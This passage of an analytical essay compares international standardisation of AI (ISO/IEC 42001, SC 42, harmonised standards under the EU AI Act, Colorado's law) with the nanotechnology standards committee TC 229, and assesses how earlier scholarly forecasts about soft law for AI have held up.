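The nearest equivalent for AI is the joint testing by government AI institutes. In 2024 several countries' institutes formed an international network. Members led by the United States, Britain and Singapore tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. Later exercises covered more languages and also AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

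Like interlaboratory comparisons, these exercises can expose differences in how institutes run a test, but they only partly serve the same purpose. In the multilingual exercise, each institute mostly tested in its own language, so differences between laboratories are hard to separate from differences between languages. The participants also had no reference model with a known correct score, comparable to a certified powder. Good agreement would show that the institutes could repeat each other's test, but not that the test measured the danger they had in mind.

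### Risk management and the 42001 certificate

TC 229's control banding method gives an employer a definite instruction, such as to enclose the process. SC 42's guidance on risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, is more general and has no table that matches types of AI system to safeguards. It adapts ISO's all-purpose risk standard, ISO 31000, and follows the same cycle, in which an organisation decides what level of risk is acceptable, identifies and assesses the risks of an AI system, treats them, and keeps checking. It resembles TC 229's ISO/TR 13121, which also leaves the organisation to decide what is acceptable.

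ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, has no counterpart among TC 229's documents. It is a management system standard, so an auditor can check an organisation against it and issue a certificate. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019 and approved the project plan a year later, and the standard took about four years from first study to publication.

An organisation that wants a certificate works through roughly these steps:

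1. It defines the scope of its management system, for example one product line or the whole company, and adopts an AI policy.
2. It sets its own criteria for risk, assesses the risks and considers the effects of its AI systems on individuals and society. ISO/IEC 42005, from May 2025, gives further guidance on those impact assessments.
3. It compares its safeguards with the standard's list of 38 controls, which cover matters such as data, documentation and responsibilities, and explains which ones it has left out.
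4. It checks its own performance through internal audits and management reviews, and corrects what it finds wrong.
5. An outside certification body examines the documents and then looks for evidence that staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

The certificate shows customers that the organisation had a working system for managing AI, within the stated scope, at the time of the audit. This is useful to know because a company with no record of who approved a model, or why, would struggle to get certified.

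A certificate gives very little information about any particular model. The auditor does not have to test whether a model is accurate, resists misuse or lacks dangerous capabilities, and the standard sets no threshold for any of these. Two companies could hold the same certificate even if one accepts much more risk, as long as each follows its own procedure. A customer also needs to read the scope, since a certificate for one service does not cover the rest of the company.

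ISO published its rules for auditors in July 2025, about six months after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its certificate. The rules, ISO/IEC 42006, set out what certification bodies must know and do. According to SC 42, schemes that certify AI products can also use the document. The committee is drafting separate guidance for those schemes, ISO/IEC 42007, and the schemes could eventually provide more information about a model than a management certificate does.

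### Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

No European law gave TC 229's documents formal legal effect. The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, relies much more on standards. It sets broad duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or education. These duties cover matters like risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, and the Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards.

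The Commission asks the European bodies CEN and CENELEC for such a standard, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts it. If the Commission accepts the standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. A company can choose another method, but it has to show that the method meets the law.

CEN and ISO share work under the Vienna Agreement, and the Europeans adopted several SC 42 documents as European standards, including the vocabulary and ISO/IEC 23894. But adoption alone gives no presumption of compliance. The ISO/IEC texts also fit the law badly in three ways, which made citing them less simple than it might have seemed.

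The first mismatch is in how risk is defined. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's objectives. In the AI Act, risk concerns the probability and severity of harm, including harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. A recruitment program that unfairly rejects a few applicants may pose a serious risk to them but only a small one to its maker's objectives.

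ISO/IEC 42001 also applies to organisations, while the Act regulates individual systems before they go on the market. ISO/IEC 23894 contains guidance rather than requirements, so an inspector has little to check. JTC 21 therefore began writing its own standards on risk management and quality management.

The two committees still cooperate. SC 42 planned a joint vote with JTC 21 on a series about functional safety. Its draft on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, deals with another of the Act's requirements. But the 2025 business plan listed using the agreements with the European bodies among the previous year's challenges, and noted that discussions were continuing.

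JTC 21 missed its deadlines. The Commission had wanted the standards by April 2025. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI. The standard creates a presumption of conformity for quality management, but not for other requirements such as a system's accuracy.

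By then the EU had postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the eight listed areas of use. Other high-risk systems, such as AI in products that already have their own safety laws, have until August 2028. Duties to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system were not delayed and began on 2 August 2026. The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

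With nanomaterials, the EU applied the law before the standards were ready. Cosmetics makers had to label nanomaterials from 2013, seven years before TC 229 published its main standard for measuring them, and companies coped with the uncertainty as best they could. With AI, late standards were a large part of the Commission's case for postponing the law. Giving a standard more legal force also gives its drafters more influence over when the law starts to apply, even if they don't want it.

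Who drafts the standards therefore matters more. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency around the bodies developing the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Critics of TC 229 had made much the same complaint when far less depended on its documents.

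### Other laws that cite AI standards

Colorado went furthest in naming ISO/IEC 42001. Its AI law, passed in May 2024, aimed to protect people from discrimination by AI systems in decisions on matters such as jobs and loans. The law listed ISO/IEC 42001 and a risk framework from the US standards institute NIST as benchmarks for judging a company's risk management. A company that found and corrected a violation could also use its compliance with a recognised framework as part of its defence.

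The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it to the end of June, so no company could use the clause in court for two years after the law passed.

Other American states have been less specific. Texas's 2025 law offers a defence to companies that follow NIST's framework or another recognised one, which could include ISO/IEC 42001, though the law doesn't name it. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. A developer could cite ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard doesn't provide a way to measure dangerous capabilities.

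## The lessons drawn for AI and how they have held up, 2020 to 2026

### The 2020 Jurimetrics issue

Scholars were drawing lessons for AI from the nanotechnology record by 2020, when SC 42 had published only one document about AI itself. That autumn the American law journal *Jurimetrics* ran a special issue on soft law, norms that set expectations but that governments do not directly enforce. Soft law includes ISO standards, codes of conduct and voluntary reporting schemes. Arizona State University's law school led the project with money from the Charles Koch Foundation. According to the ASU News article *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law*, the project examined soft law as an alternative to regulation, which "can hinder innovation and quickly become outdated". The contributors' brief was sympathetic to soft law, so their criticisms of it deserve particular attention.

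The programmes that Diana Bowman, co-author of Johnson and Bowman, studied for her 2020 article on nanotechnology included voluntary data calls, in which a government asks companies to report which nanomaterials they handle and what they know about the risks. Britain, Australia and the United States all tried this. *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology* (Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues, 2024) quotes Bowman's conclusion that the data calls "failed to achieve their objectives". In *'Soft Law' Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (2014), Gary Marchant had been just as disappointed by how few companies joined voluntary risk programmes.

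TC 229 outlasted most of these efforts. Marchant and colleagues write that many of the early schemes disappeared almost as quickly as they had appeared, but they expect the committee to remain a powerful influence. They say standards are taken up because industry writes them to fill gaps it has noticed itself. This seems right, since adopting a common way of measuring particles lets a company agree a specification with its customers, while answering a data call gives away information and may attract a regulator's attention.

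The project as a whole also came to stress incentives. Its closing article, *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020), compared nanotechnology with environmental technology, information technology and the life sciences to find what had led people to put soft law into practice. The same team then counted 634 soft law programmes for AI published by the end of 2019. Only 60 were standards, while 502 were principles, recommendations or strategies. *Soft law 2.0*, the team's summary of the count, argues that a programme needs a reason for organisations to comply and a way to check that they do. Possible reasons include avoiding a stricter law, getting insurance or research funding, and protecting a reputation.

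Voluntary oversight can work well, as it has for genetically modified food in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration asks, but does not require, developers to submit safety data before they sell a new product. Marchant and colleagues report that every company has complied, probably because a company that refused would lose the trust of regulators and the public.

The lesson about incentives has held up well. Companies can have outside auditors certify them to ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, and can show the certificate to customers. The standard is also the SC 42 document that Colorado's legislators named. Most of TC 229's documents offered neither certification nor recognition in law.

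Insurers are a less convincing source of pressure. Tournas and Bowman (2021), in *AI Insurance*, suggest that insurers could shape AI by setting premiums and refusing cover, as they once seemed likely to do for nanotechnology. Munich Re and Swiss Re, which insure other insurers, were publishing reports on nanomaterials by 2004, and the industry feared a repeat of asbestos. But insurers mostly used their existing policies. One American company launched special cover for nanomaterial manufacturers in 2010 and seems to have dropped it since. By 2021 there had been no public reports of significant claims for harm to health, so insurers had little reason to demand anything. AI could give them more reason, but nanotechnology can't show how they would respond.

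### Johnson and Bowman's case for standards

Johnson and Bowman compared TC 229 and SC 42 in December 2021. They asked which instruments could govern AI across borders and considered each candidate.

They thought treaties were too slow, and noted that treaties bind only the states that join them, not companies. Their example was the Cartagena Protocol on trade in genetically modified organisms, which the United States, Canada and Australia never ratified. A framework convention, which starts with broad principles and leaves the details for later agreements, attracts more countries but may remain weak if large ones resist stronger commitments. Calls for such a convention on nanotechnology did not lead to one. Groups of governments such as the OECD move faster, but poorer countries have little or no say in them.

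Johnson and Bowman saw promise in the two remaining options, which were standards and partnerships between governments, companies and civil society. They based their case for standards on nanotechnology, about which they made three claims.

The first lesson is that consensus standards were "the most significant tool to fill governance gaps for nanotechnologies". The evidence given is the citation study by Snir and Ravid, in which ISO came second to an American government institute. That study shows that ISO documents circulated widely among people who write workplace guidance. It does not compare standards with chemicals law, so it cannot show which mattered more, and the European record suggests that law decided most of the questions companies had to answer. The claim would be easier to defend if it were limited to soft law tools.

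The second claim is that a standards body can address more than technical matters. TC 229 did so when it took up health, the environment and consumer labelling, and SC 42 has included societal concerns since its first meeting. But TC 229 could only advise on how to word a label, because legislators decided whether shoppers had a right to see one.

The third claim is a warning that if taking part costs too much, public bodies and campaign groups stay away and the standards lose legitimacy. Bowman had already made this criticism of TC 229 with Kica in 2012, and it has held up best of the three. SC 42 has a broader membership than TC 229 had in its early years, and delegates who attend online avoid travel costs. Even so, the EU's Ombudswoman has asked for more transparency around the bodies that write AI standards. The stakes are also higher now that harmonised standards carry legal weight.

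### Testing the forecast

Johnson and Bowman predicted from this that standards bodies and mixed partnerships would become more active and more influential over the next five to ten years. They also expected the EU's push for binding law to "remain unique to Europe in the shorter term" and attempts at binding international law to struggle, except perhaps on autonomous weapons. The first five years end in December 2026.

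The paper was right about the volume of standards. SC 42 had nine documents when the paper was written and has more than 40 now. The paper was less accurate about partnerships. It expressed hope for the World Economic Forum's AI council, co-chaired by the president of Microsoft, but government institutes have run the main joint tests of AI models since 2024.

The prediction about Europe soon proved wrong. China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, three months after the article appeared, and its rules on generative AI followed in August 2023. South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the Act came into force in January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, such as those used in health care or lending. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000,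 and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Vietnam passed a general AI law in December 2025.

Some countries did behave as predicted. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties. Canada's bill died when the government ended the parliamentary session. Faveri and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that no federal law in the United States applied to systems such as large language models, but some American states and cities have passed their own laws. New York City's, passed in 2021, the year of the forecast, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit.

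Marchant and colleagues, including Bowman, put the European point better in 2024. They concluded from nanotechnology that the EU is willing to legislate alone and is likely to do so first. The EU was the first to require labels on nanomaterials in cosmetics, and other governments could choose whether to follow. What happened in AI is consistent with the EU legislating first, but not with the EU being the only one to legislate.

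The result is less clear-cut for international law. Johnson and Bowman discussed a proposed framework convention on AI, but they mistook the Council of Europe for part of the EU and called the convention unlikely because the EU was writing its own law. The Council is a separate organisation with 46 member states, and it can invite other countries to join its treaties. Its AI convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign.

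Johnson and Bowman were wrong about whether the convention would exist, but more accurate in warning that such an agreement would be shallow. A country that signs isn't bound until it ratifies, and the text is broad. It requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but leaves each considerable freedom in how to deal with private companies. It also excludes national defence, the one area where Johnson and Bowman thought binding international law might come early.

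They also expected standards to influence law more than the reverse, with legislators adopting what standards bodies had already agreed. Colorado's use of ISO/IEC 42001 fits this. In Europe the law came first and created the demand for standards, much as the 2011 definition of a nanomaterial created the demand for measurement methods. China went further and issued a mandatory national standard along with its September 2025 rule requiring labels on AI-generated content. Standards have become more influential since 2021, as predicted, but a good part of the reason is binding law, which had been expected only in Europe.

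### Engaging the public early

Andrew Maynard, who had helped coordinate American research on the risks of nanotechnology in the early 2000s, drew a different lesson with Sean Dudley in 2023. Their article in The Conversation summarised their commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology*. Early nanotechnology faced protests, a bombing campaign against researchers, and fears that self-copying machines would turn the planet into "gray goo". Maynard and Dudley argued that the field did well because it consulted widely, including people who knew little of the science, and that a 2003 American law helped make this normal. They thought AI policymakers were making the mistake of consulting chief executives and technical experts instead of a similarly broad group.

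This is a participant's account and makes no comparison with a country that consulted less. It also describes the American programme better than ISO. Maynard and Dudley list consensus standards among the results of broad engagement, yet consumer groups were almost absent from TC 229's early meetings. Any public engagement that helped nanotechnology mostly happened outside the standards committee.

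### Four lessons from 2025

The most recent attempt to draw lessons comes from CEIMIA, a centre in Montreal that supports international work on responsible AI. Faveri and colleagues wrote its November 2025 report, which compares four histories: nanomaterials, European environmental data, telecommunications and the internet. They draw four lessons for AI:

- Rules should be able to adapt as the technology changes.
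- Definitions and measurement standards should come early.
- Trust should rest on verification and not on goodwill.
- Technical experts and regulators should work together.

The nanotechnology case is NanoDefine, and TC 229 appears only as background. NanoDefine was a temporary, publicly funded project to make a single legal definition workable. Its success is a good argument for governments to fund measurement research, but it is little evidence of whether an ISO committee would have succeeded at the same task.

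The second lesson matters most for SC 42, but the nanotechnology record supports only half of it. Faveri and colleagues argue that fixing incompatible systems later takes "exponentially more effort and resources" than setting standards early, but they give no figures for this. They do report that Spain spent €48 million converting its land records to a European format. However, they don't estimate what early work would have cost, so the figure does little to support their claim.

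Timing is a bigger difficulty. The EU already had ISO's vocabulary when it wrote its own definition in 2011, yet laboratories still could not reliably tell whether a powder qualified as a nanomaterial. Faveri and colleagues rightly point out that a definition needs measurement standards to go with it. But the committee could hardly have standardised a test for the 50% threshold before the Commission had chosen it. The work could have started earlier if the Commission had asked laboratories what they could count before it chose a threshold. This supports the fourth lesson, collaboration, more than the second.

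AI is in much the same position. SC 42's vocabulary came out two years before the AI Act, which defines AI systems differently. When a law requires an "accurate" or "robust" system, somebody still has to decide how accurate or robust it must be, on which data and for whom, and a vocabulary can't settle those questions in advance.

The first two lessons can also conflict. In the environmental case, the EU fixed detailed data formats in 2007 that suited static maps but later worked poorly with live sensors and machine learning. The formats came too late for the old national systems and too early for the new technology. Faveri and colleagues prefer the NanoDefiner software, whose makers could update it when the definition of a nanomaterial changed in 2022. However, that definition changed only modestly in 11 years, while SC 42's vocabulary needed an amendment for generative AI almost as soon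 as it came out.

Verification is easier to endorse than to carry out. Telegraph networks depended on trust between governments until Britain cut Germany's undersea cables in the First World War, and modern network security assumes that any user may be hostile. Faveri and colleagues want standards for auditing and explaining AI systems so that outsiders can check a company's claims. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit provides such a check on a company's procedures. NanoDefine could check the measurements themselves, because laboratories could send each other samples of the same powder.

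Faveri and colleagues acknowledge that the nanotechnology analogy "may not fully capture generative AI's unique regulatory environment" and that their cases are mainly European and North American.

The people who draw these lessons are a small, connected group. Marchant sat on the CEIMIA report's advisory group with an ANSI vice-president and two Microsoft employees, and Google's charitable arm paid for the work. Craig Shank, who co-wrote the report, used to work at Microsoft. He had also written for the 2021 collection that included Johnson and Bowman's article, as the introduction by its editors, Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021), shows. Agreement between these publications is therefore weaker evidence for the lessons than agreement between independent groups would be, though these connections don't make the lessons wrong.

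### Nanotechnology had chemicals law behind it

Critics of the comparison can point out that nanomaterial standards mostly supplemented existing law. According to Marchant and colleagues, the EU, Australia and New Zealand reviewed their laws and found that existing rules, with some adjustments, covered most uses of nanotechnology. The United States used its existing law on toxic substances. Regulators could already demand safety data for chemicals, and the standards helped them interpret the data.

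The risks also turned out to be smaller than many people had feared. Marchant and colleagues call them "overhyped" and see no sign of a new wave of lung disease among workers who make nanomaterials. Careful handling may be part of the reason. But if the hazard was modest to begin with, we cannot judge from TC 229's record how well voluntary standards work against a severe one.

The best reply is that existing law also applies to AI. Discrimination law applies to a hiring program and medical device law to a diagnostic one, and Marchant and colleagues conclude from biotechnology that old statutes and agencies can often handle a new technology. This reply works for AI with a definite use, but much less well for general-purpose models, which developers release before anybody knows all their uses and for which there is no obvious counterpart to a chemicals agency. The objection still applies to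 these models, and standards for them would have to fill a larger role than TC 229's ever did.

### AI changes faster than ISO can write

TC 229 could spend years on an electron microscopy standard because gold particles did not change between 2012 and 2020. But AI developers replace their models within months. Marchant and colleagues say the gap between technology and regulation is "at its extreme with AI".

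Marchant answers in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* that soft law may be, as Churchill said of democracy, the worst form of governance except for all the others. Some soft law is quick, since a company can rewrite a code of conduct in a week. But ISO standards are among the slowest kinds, so the argument that soft law is faster does not carry over to them. SC 42 took a little over three years to get ISO/IEC 42001 from an approved project to publication, about as long as the EU took to get the AI Act from the Commission's proposal to its official journal.

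In the 1980s ISO sponsored a full set of networking standards, known as OSI, which lost to TCP/IP, which engineers had developed by building it and fixing what failed. Faveri and colleagues use this history to recommend collaboration, but it is also a warning that a formal standards process can lose to a quicker one.

A better defence of ISO is that it can standardise things that change slowly. A requirement to record who approved a model, or to investigate incidents, will outlast many generations of models. TC 229 made a similar choice when it began with terms and measurement. But such standards provide little information about how any particular model behaves. Tests of dangerous capabilities need frequent revision, so a body that can update them in weeks is better placed to maintain them.

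### A few companies control the leading models

Thousands of firms make, buy or use nanomaterials, and they need common terms to trade with each other. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and their customers will probably still buy if each company writes its own safety tests and publishes the results however it likes. On this view, the commercial demand for standards that sustained TC 229 is missing for the most capable models, where the risks are greatest.

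Large companies shaped nanotechnology's early rules too. Marchant and colleagues list a code of conduct from the chemical company BASF and the DuPont framework behind TC 229's guidance on evaluating risk among the few voluntary tools that lasted. Having only a few AI developers may even make agreement easier, since there are fewer parties to persuade and governments can deal with each of them directly. Business customers can also insist on a certificate, which gives even a dominant company some reason to get one.

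Expertise is the harder problem. Government laboratories and agencies employed most of the regular delegates at TC 229's early meetings, so the committee had many specialists who did not work for manufacturers. Anybody with an electron microscope could check a company's powder. In AI, the companies that build the most advanced models hold much of the knowledge about testing them, and outsiders often need permission to examine a model closely. The government institutes could run their first joint test on Llama 3.1 without that permission because Meta had released the model for anyone to download. For a closed model, they depend on the developer for more access than ordinary customers get, unless a law requires the developer to provide it.
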